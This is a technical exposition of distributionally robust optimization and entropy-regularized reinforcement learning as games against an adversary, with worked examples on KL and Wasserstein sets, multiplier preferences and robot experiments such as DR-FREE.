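With two states, an agent can describe Γ by a range for p. With thousands of states, or a continuous quantity such as a travel time, it needs a general rule for which distributions to include. Distributionally robust optimization, a branch of operations research, usually starts from a reference distribution Q, such as the frequencies in a record of past cases. Γ is then a ball around Q, containing every distribution within a certain distance, called the radius. The agent applies the robust Bayes rule to this set. Robust control, an older branch of engineering, designs controllers that still work when the model of the machine is somewhat wrong.

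*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the method to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. It presents the method as a compromise between optimizing against one estimated distribution and guarding against every state in a set, as in Wald's rule. An agent that relies on one estimate tends to choose acts that look good because of errors in the estimate, and is disappointed later, while guarding against every state can be overly conservative.

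### What each kind of set lets Nature do

A KL ball contains every P with KL(P, Q) ≤ ρ. Nature can make the states in the reference distribution Q more or less probable but cannot add new ones, because the divergence is infinite if P gives a positive probability to a state that has zero probability under Q. If an agent's record of 20 cases contains no failure of its model, then p is 0 in Q and in every other member of the ball, so the agent takes the bold plan however large it makes the radius. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out that a KL ball around a finite sample also contains no continuous distribution, so if the agent has recorded 20 travel times and their true distribution is continuous, no such ball contains it.

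Swapping the arguments removes the first problem. The ball then contains every P with KL(Q, P) ≤ ρ, which are the distributions that make the record reasonably probable. With a radius of 0.1 and a record without failures, the failure probability p can be as high as 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 0.095.

A Wasserstein ball instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. Nature can therefore move probability to states that have never occurred, and moving it to nearby states uses less of the ball's radius than moving it to remote ones. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) prefers these balls for rare events for this reason. If "right" and "wrong" are one unit apart, a ball of radius 0.05 around the failure-free record allows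 any p up to 0.05. But the agent has to decide how far apart the states are, which KL divergence does not require.

The worst case over a Wasserstein ball is sometimes simple. If the loss is a convex function of an unbounded quantity, Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst expected loss is the expected loss under Q plus the radius times the steepest slope of the loss. For example, if the loss never rises by more than 2 per minute of delay, and approaches that rate for long delays, a radius of 3 minutes adds 6 to the expected loss. In another version of the problem, Nature may shift every data point by up to a fixed distance, and the agent minimizes its average loss on the worst shift of each point. Engineers train neural networks this way to resist adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes).

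*Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that a Wasserstein ball of radius zero contains only the distribution of the recorded data, while a ball as wide as the whole state space gives classical robust optimization. Kuhn and colleagues cite an investment result in which the best portfolio approaches an equal split among all available assets as the radius grows.

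Moment constraints define the set by properties such as a given mean and variance, instead of by a ball. The set contains every distribution with those properties, and Nature can choose very strange ones. Suppose a quantity has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent loses 1 if it reaches 3. The expected loss is about 0.00135 under a normal distribution. But a distribution that puts probability 0.1 on 3 and 0.9 on −1/3 has the same mean and standard deviation, and its expected loss is 0.1, about 74 times as large. More data does not help once the agent knows the mean and variance, because the set still contains this distribution.

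These three families are still the standard ones. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) builds its method from sets that can each come from a different family.

### The worst case in a KL ball

To find an act's worst expected loss, it looks as though we must search through every distribution in the ball. For a KL ball, we can instead search for a single number λ:

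largest E_P[ℓ] over the ball = infimum over λ > 0 of { λρ + λ ln E_Q[exp(ℓ/λ)] }.

Here ℓ(x) is the loss of the act in state x, and E_P and E_Q are expected values under P and Q. The right-hand side is the dual of the original problem. To derive it for a finite number of states, we tilt Q towards the states with high losses:

P_λ(x) = Q(x) exp(ℓ(x)/λ) / Z, where Z = E_Q[exp(ℓ/λ)].

This is the exponential pattern of the maximum entropy principle, with Q as the base and the loss as the averaged quantity. Substituting P_λ into the definition of KL divergence gives, for any P in the ball,

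E_P[ℓ] = λ ln Z + λ KL(P, Q) − λ KL(P, P_λ).

KL(P, Q) is at most ρ and KL(P, P_λ) is never negative, so E_P[ℓ] is at most λρ + λ ln Z. This holds for every λ, so the worst expected loss cannot exceed the infimum of these bounds.

Nature can also reach the infimum. As λ falls, KL(P_λ, Q) rises. When it equals ρ, P_λ is on the edge of the ball and its expected loss equals the bound, λρ + λ ln Z. If the ball is so large that P_λ never reaches the edge, Nature can put all the probability on the worst state that Q allows, and the bound approaches the loss in that state as λ approaches zero.

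In the three-plan example, the reference distribution has p = 0.1, and the worst case is again the highest p in the set.

| Radius in nats | Highest p | Cautious | Middle | Bold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.114 | 4 | 2.34 | 2.27 | Bold |
| 0.01 | 0.145 | 4 | 2.43 | 2.90 | Middle |
| 0.1 | 0.257 | 4 | 2.77 | 5.14 | Middle |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 4 | 3.49 | 9.90 | Middle |
| 1 | 0.689 | 4 | 4.07 | 13.78 | Cautious |

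The dual gives the same figures. For the bold plan at a radius of 0.01, the best λ is about 47, and the two terms are 0.47 and 2.43, which add up to 2.90. The agent switches from the bold plan to the middle one at a radius of about 0.0016, where the highest p in the ball is 2/17, and to the cautious plan at about 0.93, where the highest p is 2/3. When the radius is above ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the ball contains every distribution and the rule is the same as Wald's.

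### The dual and the entropy maximum

The ball is convex because a mixture of two distributions is never further from Q, in KL divergence, than the further of the two. It is also closed, so Grünwald and Dawid's theorem applies when the number of states is finite and the losses are bounded. For example, at a radius of 0.1, the generalized entropy reaches its maximum of 2.77 at p = 0.257, where the middle plan is the best response.

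Practitioners usually minimize the dual over the act and λ together rather than look for this distribution. This turns a two-player game into an ordinary minimization. The computation needs only averages under Q, which the agent can estimate from samples, and the problem stays convex if the loss is convex in the act. Kuhn and colleagues give similar duals for a wide class of divergences and for Wasserstein balls.

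Solving the dual does not always identify the distribution the agent is preparing for. At a radius of 1 the robust choice is the cautious plan, which has the same loss in both states. Tilting Q by this plan's losses therefore leaves p at 0.1, where the bold plan would be the best response. The distributions with the greatest entropy have p between 2/3 and 0.689. The dual also evaluates one act at a time, so an agent that might benefit from randomizing has to add mixtures to its list of acts. Kuhn and colleagues report that stochastic gradient methods, which improve a solution using small random samples of data, are unstable when applied directly to the duals of divergence balls. Some algorithms return to the two-player form for this reason.

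### Putting a price on departures from the model

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought robust control into economics around 2001. In their multiplier preferences, Nature can choose any distribution but pays a price of λ for each nat of divergence from Q. The agent evaluates an act by

largest value of { E_P[ℓ] − λ KL(P, Q) } = λ ln E_Q[exp(ℓ/λ)].

The equality follows from the identity above if we move λ KL(P, Q) to the left-hand side. A large λ means that the agent trusts its model. The agent becomes an ordinary Bayesian as λ goes to infinity and approaches Wald's rule as λ falls to zero.

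In the example, an agent that does not randomize takes the cautious plan if λ is below 0.44, the middle plan if λ is between 0.44 and about 64, and the bold plan if λ is higher. At λ = 10, the cautious, middle and bold plans score 4, 2.34 and 4.94. Nature raises p to 0.13 against the middle plan and to 0.45 against the bold one, because the same departure from Q increases the bold plan's expected loss more. In a KL ball, both plans face the same highest p. λ has the same units as the losses, so if all the losses double, λ must double too for the agent's behaviour to stay the same, whereas a radius in nats needs no adjustment.

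Grünwald and Dawid's argument also applies to this version, with H(P) − λ KL(P, Q) as the quantity to maximize. Randomizing now matters more, because for any λ between about 16 and 110 the maximum is at p = 2/17, where the bold and middle plans tie, and the best act is a mixture of the two.

The formula ranks acts by the expected value of exp(ℓ/λ), so a Bayesian who trusts Q but whose disutility grows exponentially with the loss would make the same choices. To tell this Bayesian from a robust agent, we need to know which probabilities the agent doubts. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent (2023) distinguish doubt about the prior (the weights on different models) from doubt about the likelihood (what each model implies about outcomes). They argue that the axioms other economists proposed for multiplier preferences describe doubt about the prior, although their own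 original concern was that the models themselves might be wrong.

Ellsberg's urn shows why it matters which probabilities the agent doubts. Suppose a winning bet has a utility of 90, λ is 30, and the agent thinks it equally likely that the urn holds 0 or 60 black balls. If it doubts only those equal weights, it prefers a bet on red, worth 30, to a bet on black, worth 17.0, because the chance of red is 1/3 in either case. If it instead applies the formula to the overall probabilities of red and black, which are both 1/3, each bet is worth 11.4 and it is indifferent between them.

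### Setting the radius from data

If a ball contains the true distribution with a probability of 95%, then with at least that probability the worst expected loss over the ball is an upper bound on the true expected loss, for every act at once. This basic guarantee in Kuhn and colleagues' survey requires the record to consist of independent draws from the distribution the agent will face. If the world has changed since the record was made, the record cannot determine the ball's radius.

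For a small radius, the worst expected loss in a KL ball is approximately

expected loss under Q + √(2ρ) × standard deviation of the loss under Q.

If the radius is 1.92/N, where N is the number of cases, the second term is 1.96 standard deviations divided by √N, the usual 95% margin of error for an average. With 20 cases the radius is 0.096 and p can be as high as 0.25, so the agent takes the middle plan. The approximation is rough for so few cases, since the exact confidence interval reaches 0.32. If the failure rate stays at one in ten, the bold plan becomes the robust choice after about 1,170 cases.

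A ball of this size is large enough to bound the expected loss of one act, but with many states it usually does not contain the true distribution. With 100 states, the radius needed to contain it with 95% probability is about 61.6/N, which is 32 times as large and makes the margin above the expected loss nearly six times as wide. Much of the over-conservatism in this field comes from requiring more coverage than the decision needs. Kuhn and colleagues describe results in which the smaller radius is enough to estimate the lowest expected loss that any act can achieve, with coverage that becomes exact as N grows.

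Wasserstein balls have a more serious version of this problem. If the state consists of d numbers, with d greater than 2, the radius that guarantees coverage shrinks only in proportion to N to the power −1/d. Halving the radius takes 2^d times as much data, or 1,024 times as much when d is 10. This rate is essentially the best possible for covering the whole distribution. For some linear prediction problems, however, a radius proportional to 1/√N is enough, because only one combination of the numbers affects the loss. Kuhn and colleagues also report that if the radius shrinks faster than 1/√N, the robust method ends up behaving like ordinary optimization on the recorded data, and if it shrinks more slowly, the caution outweighs the sampling error it is supposed to guard against. They consider the statistical theory of the field underexplored, despite ample evidence that robust decisions can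 do better in practice.

### Prediction sets and the max-min rule

Conformal prediction is another way to get coverage from data. It turns a model's prediction into a set of outcomes that contains the true one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, ask what kind of agent should use such sets. The sets suit an agent that wants to guarantee a level of utility in 90% of cases and to make that level as high as possible on average. In finance this level is known as value at risk. An agent that maximizes expected utility is better served by calibrated probabilities, which match observed frequencies.

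Such an agent should take the act whose lowest utility over the prediction set is highest, which is Wald's rule restricted to the set. Kiyani and colleagues prove that this rule is minimax optimal if the agent knows only that the sets have the stated coverage, so that Γ contains every distribution consistent with it. They also prove that the best achievable guarantee always comes from applying this rule to some well-designed family of sets. The best sets depend on the agent's utilities and need not consist of the most probable outcomes. In experiments on medical diagnosis and recommendation systems, their method gave higher utility than other conformal methods that were equally safe.

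The guarantee does not cover the remaining 10% of cases. In the three-plan example the model is right 90% of the time, so a predictor that always reports the set {right} has 90% coverage. The agent then always takes the bold plan, and would do so even if that plan lost 20,000 when the model was wrong. Maximin expected utility would take the larger loss into account. Coverage is also an average, so the sets might be wrong for every case in some small group.

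### When Nature chooses again at every step

In a sequence of decisions, the agent must also decide how Nature's choices at different steps are related. A set is rectangular if Nature can choose from it at every step regardless of its earlier choices. For example, the earlier pair of 50-cent coin bets could be settled by separate tosses, the first for the bet on heads and the second for the bet on tails. If the coin's bias is fixed, the total expected gain is still 10 cents. With a rectangular set, the probability of heads can be 0.4 on the first toss and 0.6 on the second. The worst case is then an expected loss of 12 cents, so the agent declines both bets.

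Timidity also grows with the number of steps. Suppose an agent has independent estimates of the costs of a project's ten stages, each with a standard error of 1. A 95% margin for the total is 1.96 × √10, or about 6.2, because errors at different stages partly cancel. A rectangular set allows every cost to be at the top of its range at once. To cover all ten costs together with 95% confidence, each range must extend 2.8 in both directions, so the worst total is 28 above the estimate.

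Rectangular sets are popular because they make the problem easy to solve. The agent can start at the last step, find the worst case there, and work backwards. A plan that is best at the start remains best later, because Nature's earlier choices do not limit its later ones. Without this structure, finding the robust policy in a Markov decision process is NP-hard in general.

Several remedies link Nature's choices across steps. One limits how many steps Nature can depart from the reference model. Another makes the uncertain probabilities depend on a few shared factors, so Nature cannot make the same coin favour heads at one step and tails at the next. A third gives Nature one KL budget for the whole sequence. Suppose the agent commits to one plan for ten decisions, and under Q the model fails independently each time. The agent takes the middle plan if the radius is 0.01 at every step. If 0.01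 is instead the total budget for all ten steps, the worst total loss is ten times the worst single loss at a radius of 0.001, so the agent takes the bold plan.

A total budget makes it harder to work backwards, because the agent must track how much of it Nature has already used. Multiplier preferences avoid this difficulty by using a fixed penalty rate instead. The agent can then replace the loss at each step with the current loss plus the value of continuing, and apply the same exponential formula again. The methods for robots in the next section use the same recursion.

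### Concern that depends on how well the model fits

So far, the penalty λ has stayed fixed while the agent learns. In a model by the economist Giacomo Lanzani, the agent updates its beliefs about several models by Bayes' rule, and its concern about misspecification rises when the models fit the data badly and falls when they fit well. This can make the agent alternate between safe and risky acts forever. *Complexity and Misspecification* (Fudenberg and Mudekereza, 2026) gives the example of a central bank that can fix its exchange rate or let it float under management. Floating works better if the bank's model is reliable. When a forecast fails, the bank becomes more concerned and fixes the rate. A calm period follows, the model fits again, and the bank returns to floating. The bank loses credibility with each reversal.

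Fudenberg and Mudekereza add a preference for simple explanations. The objective still penalizes nature for KL divergence from the model, but now also adds a penalty of μ for each nat of Shannon entropy in the distribution nature chooses, so nature favours bad scenarios concentrated on a few outcomes. They prove that a high enough μ ends the cycles between one safe and one risky act, and that the agent settles on one of them. In the central bank example, the added stability can raise long-run payoffs.

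In one of their examples, a risky act pays 1 or 0 and a safe act always pays 0.4. An optimistic model gives the risky act a 0.7 chance of paying 1, and a pessimistic model gives it 0.3. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.6 to the optimistic model and the divergence penalty has weight 1. With μ = 0, the risky act is worth 0.435, so the agent prefers it to the safe act. With μ = 0.5, the risky act is worth 0.695 and the safe act 0.747, so the agent switches to the safe act.

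This switch depends on both models arbitrarily treating the outcome under the safe act as a fair coin toss, although the toss does not affect the payoff. Nature's objective includes a penalty for the entropy of that toss, which raises the value of the safe act by 0.347. If the irrelevant outcome had probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 instead, the safe act would be worth only 0.41 and the agent would keep choosing the risky one. Jaynes's principle has a similar weakness, since its result depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities.

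## Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning as a game against an adversary

The methods in the previous section protect an agent against a set of models that its designer wrote down in advance. One popular way of training robots gives some protection without any such set. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step it observes its state, which here means the situation it is in, and draws an action from its policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for randomness and maximizes the expected value of

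Σ [ r(s, a) + α H(π(·|s)) ], summed over all steps.

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and H(π(·|s)) is the Shannon entropy of the policy's action probabilities in that state. The temperature α sets how much reward one nat of entropy is worth. Engineers usually add the entropy bonus because it helps the agent explore and stabilizes training, but it also makes the agent robust to some changes in its rewards and environment.

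### Whose entropy the agent maximizes

Grünwald and Dawid also maximize an entropy, but it is the entropy of Nature's distribution over states of the world. In their theorem, the agent looks for the distribution that would hurt it most and prepares for it. The bonus above rewards the agent for making its own actions unpredictable. An agent can prepare for the worst distribution without acting unpredictably. With p between 0.05 and 0.4 in the three-plan example, the robust Bayes act is always to take the middle plan, and a policy that always takes the same plan has zero entropy. The two entropies are easy to confuse because under logarithmic loss the agent's robust act is itself a distribution, and it equals Nature's.

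To connect them, we need a second player who can change the agent's rewards. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, showed that such a player is implicit in the objective. They consider a single decision in which the agent pays for departing from a reference policy p₀. It chooses the policy p that maximizes

Σ p(x) r(x) − α KL(p, p₀), summed over all actions x.

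If p₀ is uniform over n actions, the KL divergence is ln n minus the entropy of p, so the penalty and the entropy bonus differ by a constant and lead to the same policy. That policy has the exponential form found in the maximum entropy principle, with each action's probability proportional to p₀(x) exp(r(x)/α).

### One decision, worked through

In Ortega and Lee's game, the agent chooses its policy first. The adversary then subtracts a cost C(x) from the reward of each action and pays the agent a price that grows exponentially with the costs. A negative cost raises a reward and lowers the price. At a temperature of 1, the agent's result is

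Σ p(x) [r(x) − C(x)] + Σ p₀(x) exp(C(x)) − 1.

Setting the derivative with respect to each C(x) to zero gives the adversary's best costs, C(x) = ln [p(x)/p₀(x)]. Substituting them back leaves the expected reward minus the KL divergence, which is the agent's original objective.

Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 0, the temperature is 1 and the reference policy is uniform. The best policy takes the first action with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.731, and the second with probability 0.269. The adversary subtracts 0.380 from the first action's reward and adds 0.620 to the second's, so both rewards become 0.620. The table compares this policy with three others.

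| Chance of taking the better action | Expected reward without the adversary | Expected reward after the adversary's move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.307 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.532 |
| 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.620 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that always takes the better action earns the most if nobody interferes, but the adversary can concentrate its interference on that action. If the agent instead takes both actions equally often, the adversary has nothing to exploit, but the agent gives up half the reward.

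Ortega and Lee prove that when the agent follows its best policy, the adversary's best costs make the agent indifferent between its actions. Under any other policy, the actions end up with different values. For example, if the agent takes the better action 90% of the time, that action ends up worth 0.412 and the other 1.609. We can read the adversary's costs as a forecast. If the adversary forecasts that the agent will take action x with probability q(x) and sets C(x) = ln [q(x)/p₀(x)], the price is always 1. The adversary then controls only the −ln q(x) term in the agent's result, which is the logarithmic loss of its forecast, so it does best by forecasting the agent's true policy.

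This is Grünwald and Dawid's game with the roles exchanged. The agent chooses a distribution, as Nature does in their game, and the adversary chooses a forecast, as their agent does. The regularized objective is the generalized entropy of the agent's policy, calculated from the adversary's losses. The forecast of 0.731 and 0.269 is an equalizer because it gives the agent 0.620 whatever the agent does.

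Different penalties imply different adversaries. Ortega and Lee note that with no penalty, the adversary cannot change the rewards. An investor who subtracts a multiple of the variance from a portfolio's expected return is playing against an adversary whose own penalty grows with the square of the changes it makes to the returns.

### Which rewards the adversary can choose

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, turn the adversary's price into a set of rewards. With a KL penalty, the set contains every change in which the reductions Δ(x) satisfy

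Σ p₀(x) exp(Δ(x)/α) ≤ 1.

For every reward function in this set, the agent's policy earns at least the value of the regularized objective. The condition prevents the adversary from lowering one reward without raising another in the same state. With a uniform reference policy over n actions, the adversary can't lower any reward by more than α ln n.

Brekelmans and colleagues extend the argument to sequences of decisions by replacing the reward with the reward plus the value of continuing. In one example, an agent crosses a grid to collect a reward of 5 and loses 1 whenever it steps into water. Next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving to the goal and raises the reward for moving towards the water, until the agent is indifferent between its moves. They also derive the sets for a wider family of penalties, the α-divergences. With some of these penalties, the best policy can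 give an action zero probability, and the agent is then no longer indifferent between all its actions.

In 2021, Eysenbach and Levine, in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, had proved a similar result for the entropy bonus itself, in what they call a simple extension of work by Grünwald and Dawid and others. For a policy that gives every action a positive probability, their set contains every reward function r′ for which

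the expected value of Σ ln Σ exp[r(s, a) − r′(s, a)] is at most ε.

The inner sum is over actions, and the outer sum is over the steps of an episode. The temperature is 1. The expected value depends on which states the policy visits, so the set depends on the policy. The adversary has one budget, ε, for the whole episode, and it can make large changes in states the agent rarely reaches.

They concluded that maximum-entropy learning is not robust with respect to the reward function it trains on. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, the regularized objective is ln(e + 1) = 1.313 with the entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty. No policy can earn 1.313 when the highest reward is 1, so the set of rewards for which the agent is guaranteed 1.313 cannot include the original rewards. Brekelmans and colleagues get the opposite result by using the KL penalty, which lowers the guarantee by ln 2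 to 0.620 without changing how the agent behaves.

### Changes in how the world responds

Eysenbach and Levine's main theorem concerns the dynamics, which are the probabilities p(s′|s, a) of reaching each next state s′. It applies to tasks of T steps with positive rewards. To be robust with respect to a reward r, the agent must train on a more pessimistic reward,

(1/T) ln r(s, a) + the entropy of the next state.

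The set of dynamics contains every p′ for which the expected value of Σ ln Σ p(s′|s, a)/p′(s′|s, a) is at most ε, where the inner sum is over all actions and next states. The theorem shows that for every p′ in this set, the regularized return under the reward r is at least exp(J + ln T), where J is the regularized return under the pessimistic reward and the original dynamics. A corollary gives the same bound for the return without the bonus when the adversary can change both rewards and dynamics.

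When the actions are discrete, ε is at least T times the average entropy of the policy. A higher temperature therefore gives a larger set. But the designer learns the set's size only after training, because it depends on the resulting policy.

As stated, the theorem is slightly too strong. Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions that both pay 1 and lead to the same next state. The bound is then 2, but choosing evenly under the original dynamics, which belong to the set, gives a regularized return of only 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) subtracts ε in its versions of these guarantees. In this example ε is at least ln 2, so subtracting it inside the exponential lowers the bound to 1 or less.

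The logarithm in the pessimistic reward also makes the agent averse to large losses, to a degree that depends on where zero is on the reward scale. If we subtract the three plans' losses from 21 to get rewards, the average logarithms at p = 0.1 are 2.83 for the cautious plan, 2.93 for the middle plan and 2.74 for the bold plan. The middle plan is now the best and the bold plan the worst. If we subtract the losses from 1,000 instead, the bold plan is the best again. An agent that maximizes expected reward would make the same choice on either scale.

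Ashlag and colleagues prove that no entropy bonus that depends only on the policy and the original dynamics can exactly reproduce worst-case performance over a set of dynamics. If all rewards are equal, changing the dynamics cannot affect the return, so the bonus would have to be zero. Because the bonus does not depend on the rewards, it would have to be zero for every other reward function too.

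### Tests with obstacles and displaced targets

Eysenbach and Levine compared maximum-entropy and ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robots. In one task, they trained a robot arm to push a puck to a goal, then added an obstacle. The ordinary policy always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy policy used many routes and often got past it.

In another task, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search program moved the hole to the worst position within a given distance. Both methods succeeded almost every time when the hole moved slightly. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy still worked, and beyond that neither did.

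Robustness depended on the amount of entropy. When Eysenbach and Levine pushed the puck aside in the middle of an episode, only the policy with the highest temperature coped with the larger displacements. With a high temperature, maximum-entropy RL also did at least as well as two algorithms designed for robustness on tasks where the masses of objects had changed. Adding random noise to an ordinary policy did not work as well. In a navigation task, the noise helped the agent get around a new obstacle but also pushed it into areas with a high penalty. The maximum-entropy policy was nearly deterministic close to those areas and more random elsewhere.

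The theorem does not explain the result with the obstacle. If a wall makes a move impossible, p′ is zero for a transition that used to have a positive probability, and the ratio p/p′ is infinite. If the policy sometimes attempts this move, the expected divergence is infinite, so the new dynamics lie outside the set however large ε is.

Later tests suggest that how well an agent copes with obstacles depends on the kind of variety it has learned. Ashlag and colleagues compared a bonus for the entropy of the agent's actions with a bonus for the entropy of the states it visits. They argue that randomness in actions tends to spread around a single route, which a large obstacle can block, while a state bonus encourages the agent to learn different routes. They trained each method 25 times and tested every policy in 200 episodes.

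When they put a long wall in a maze or in front of the puck's goal, agents with a state bonus succeeded clearly more often than those with an action bonus. When they scattered small obstacles across the maze, agents with an action bonus did slightly better. They used the strongest bonus that lowered performance in the original environment by less than 5%. This may be why the action bonus did less well against obstacles than in Eysenbach and Levine's tests, where robustness appeared only at fairly high temperatures.

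A state bonus has its own adversary, whose power depends on the temperature. Suppose there are 100 states and the adversary's budget is 0.1. At a temperature close to zero, it can lower the reward by at most 0.1 in any state. At a very high temperature, only the average reduction is limited to 0.1, so it can take 10 from a single state. The state bonus is also harder to estimate. When Ashlag and colleagues estimated it from only four episodes at a time, its advantage over the action bonus largely disappeared. Performance in the original environment hardly changed, so a designer who tested the agent only there would have missed the loss.

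Entropy can also make an agent avoid states in which few actions are safe, such as the edge of a cliff. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) finds this effect when it combines the action bonus with penalties for failure. The agent then stays safe even when its actions are noisier than in training.

However, a preference for variety can also lead an agent to take more risk. Ashlag and colleagues prove that for every temperature there are environments in which either bonus lowers the average return in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%, by an arbitrarily large amount. The bonus rewards variety even when the additional routes have unpredictable results.

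### Putting the set of models into the objective

Shafiei, Jesawada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making*, instead start from an explicit set of environment models. Their method, DR-FREE, takes a model learned from data and puts a KL ball around its prediction for each state and action. The radius can be larger where the agent trusts its model less. The agent minimizes the maximum free energy over the models in these balls. Free energy here is the expected loss plus the KL divergence of the agent's behaviour and its consequences from a reference distribution.

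As with the KL balls of the previous section, finding the worst case requires a search for only one number. The result is a cost of ambiguity for each action, and the policy is

reference probability × exp(−cost of the action − cost of ambiguity),

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The agent is therefore less likely to take actions whose consequences it cannot predict well. Unlike Eysenbach and Levine's method, this one does not need a modified reward, and the designer knows the set before training.

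A KL ball can also include obstacles, because Nature can make a likely outcome impossible as long as the outcome that replaces it has some probability under the model. If the model gives a 1% chance that the robot will stay where it is, a wall that always stops the robot has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the model.

Shafiei and colleagues tested DR-FREE on small wheeled robots that had to cross a 3 by 2 metre arena without hitting obstacles. They added an error to the positions in the training data to make the robot's model wrong. With DR-FREE, the robot reached its goal in every experiment. With the radius set to zero, it crashed unless the direct path was clear.

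They also compared DR-FREE with maximum diffusion learning, or MaxDiff, which generalizes maximum-entropy learning by encouraging the agent's whole path to spread out. DR-FREE succeeded from all 12 starting positions, while MaxDiff succeeded only when the direct path was clear. This comparison used a planning horizon of two steps, MaxDiff's weakest setting. With a better horizon and more samples, MaxDiff also succeeded from all 12.

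On a simulated four-legged robot, DR-FREE achieved the highest average return over 30 runs and never entered a state that the simulator classifies as a failure. MaxDiff failed in 20% of episodes and a standard planning method in 23%. DR-FREE with a radius of zero failed in only 6%, or about two runs, so the failure rates alone are weak evidence that using a set of models helped.

A larger radius did not always make the robot safer. When Shafiei and colleagues increased it by 50%, the robot drove into an obstacle. The cost of ambiguity is the radius plus a second term, which stops growing once the radius is large enough. Differences in the radius then mostly determine what the robot does. In this experiment the radius was smallest near the goal, so the robot headed there without avoiding the obstacle.

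### Learning the model and the reward

DR-FREE needs a model and a loss function from the start. Jesawada, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Robust Control*, let the agent learn both while it acts. They use MaxDiff to construct the reference distribution by spreading out the model's predictions as far as a KL limit allows. They also keep DR-FREE's balls around the learned model.

They also extend the guarantee to errors in the loss function by treating the running total of losses as part of the state, with random noise of standard deviation σ. An error of up to Δ in the loss at one step then looks like a change in the dynamics, and the agent can allow for it by increasing the radius by Δ²/(2σ²). With σ = 1, the increase is 0.125 nats for an error of 0.5 and 12.5 nats for an error of 5.

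On a simulated two-legged running robot, Jesawada and colleagues' method reached the goal in 18 of 20 trials, and MaxDiff reached it in 6 of 20. They also trained a policy in simulation and transferred it to a real robot arm without further adjustment. The arm picked up a cube and put it down elsewhere, lifting it over an obstacle when one was in the way. They describe these runs as representative and do not give a success rate for the real arm.

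They report five trials at each of several radii for a pick-and-place task with obstacles. They give each radius as a multiple of their default radius, and each cost relative to the cost at that default.

| Multiple of the default radius | Success rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.87 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.01 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 80% | 1.24 |
| 100 | 60% | 9.50 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 56.8 |
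| 2,000 | 0% | 148 |

The set of models nearly halved the cost but did not improve the success rate, which was already 100% without it. As the radius grew, the arm headed more directly for the goal and collided more often.

The definition of the radius explains this. Jesawada and colleagues set it to the KL divergence of a distribution centred on the goal from the model's prediction of the next state. This mostly measures how far from the goal the robot expects to be. Suppose an action should leave the robot 1 metre from the goal, and the goal distribution has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The radius is 50 nats if the prediction has the same standard deviation, but only 3.1 nats if the prediction's standard deviation is 0.5 metres, although the robot then knows less about what will happen. The comparison with MaxDiff therefore doesn't isolate the effect of robustness, because the radius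 also gives the robot an incentive to move towards the goal.

### The three plans with an entropy bonus

In the three-plan example, an agent with an entropy bonus starts from its best guess that p = 0.1, which gives the plans expected losses of 4, 2.3 and 2.0. The table shows how often the agent takes each plan and its expected loss if p is 0.1, as it guessed, and if p is 0.4.

| Policy | Cautious | Middle | Bold | Loss at p = 0.1 | Loss at p = 0.4 |
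|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.01 | 7.77 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 2.26 | 5.82 |
| Temperature 10 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 2.69 | 5.16 |
| Equal chances | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.77 | 5.07 |
| Always the middle plan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 | 3.20 |

At every temperature, the bold plan remains the most likely choice, and the agent never takes the cautious plan more than a third of the time. Raising the temperature makes the agent vary its choices more, but it gives no preference to plans that would hold up if the model were wrong. At temperatures of 10 and above, the agent does worse than one that always takes the middle plan, whichever value of p is correct.

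The reward guarantee does not help here. A higher p raises the expected losses of the middle and bold plans and lowers no plan's loss. Brekelmans and colleagues' set allows one reward to fall only if another rises, so it contains no p above 0.1 at any temperature. With Ashlag and colleagues' formula, we can enlarge the set by giving the adversary a budget and subtracting it from the guarantee. At a temperature of 1, including p = 0.4 requires a budget of 4.91, which guarantees the agent only an expected loss of at most 7.38. By contrast, a KL ball that reaches p = 0.4 leads the agent to the middle plan, with a worst expected loss of 3.2.

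Eysenbach and Levine suggest that reward robustness may be useful when the designer has specified the reward wrongly, but the size of the error matters a great deal. Suppose one of 100 actions exploits a fault in the scoring, earning 50 when its true value is −50, and the other 99 are correctly scored 0. At a temperature of 1, the adversary can lower a reward by at most ln 100, or 4.6, and the agent takes the faulty action almost every time. For the adversary to be able to lower a reward by 100, the full size of the error, the temperature must be at least 21.7. At 21.7, the agent still takes the faulty action 9% of the time and chooses evenly among the others the rest of the time, for a true expected reward of −4.6.

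## Quantilizers as a minimax rule for an unknown objective

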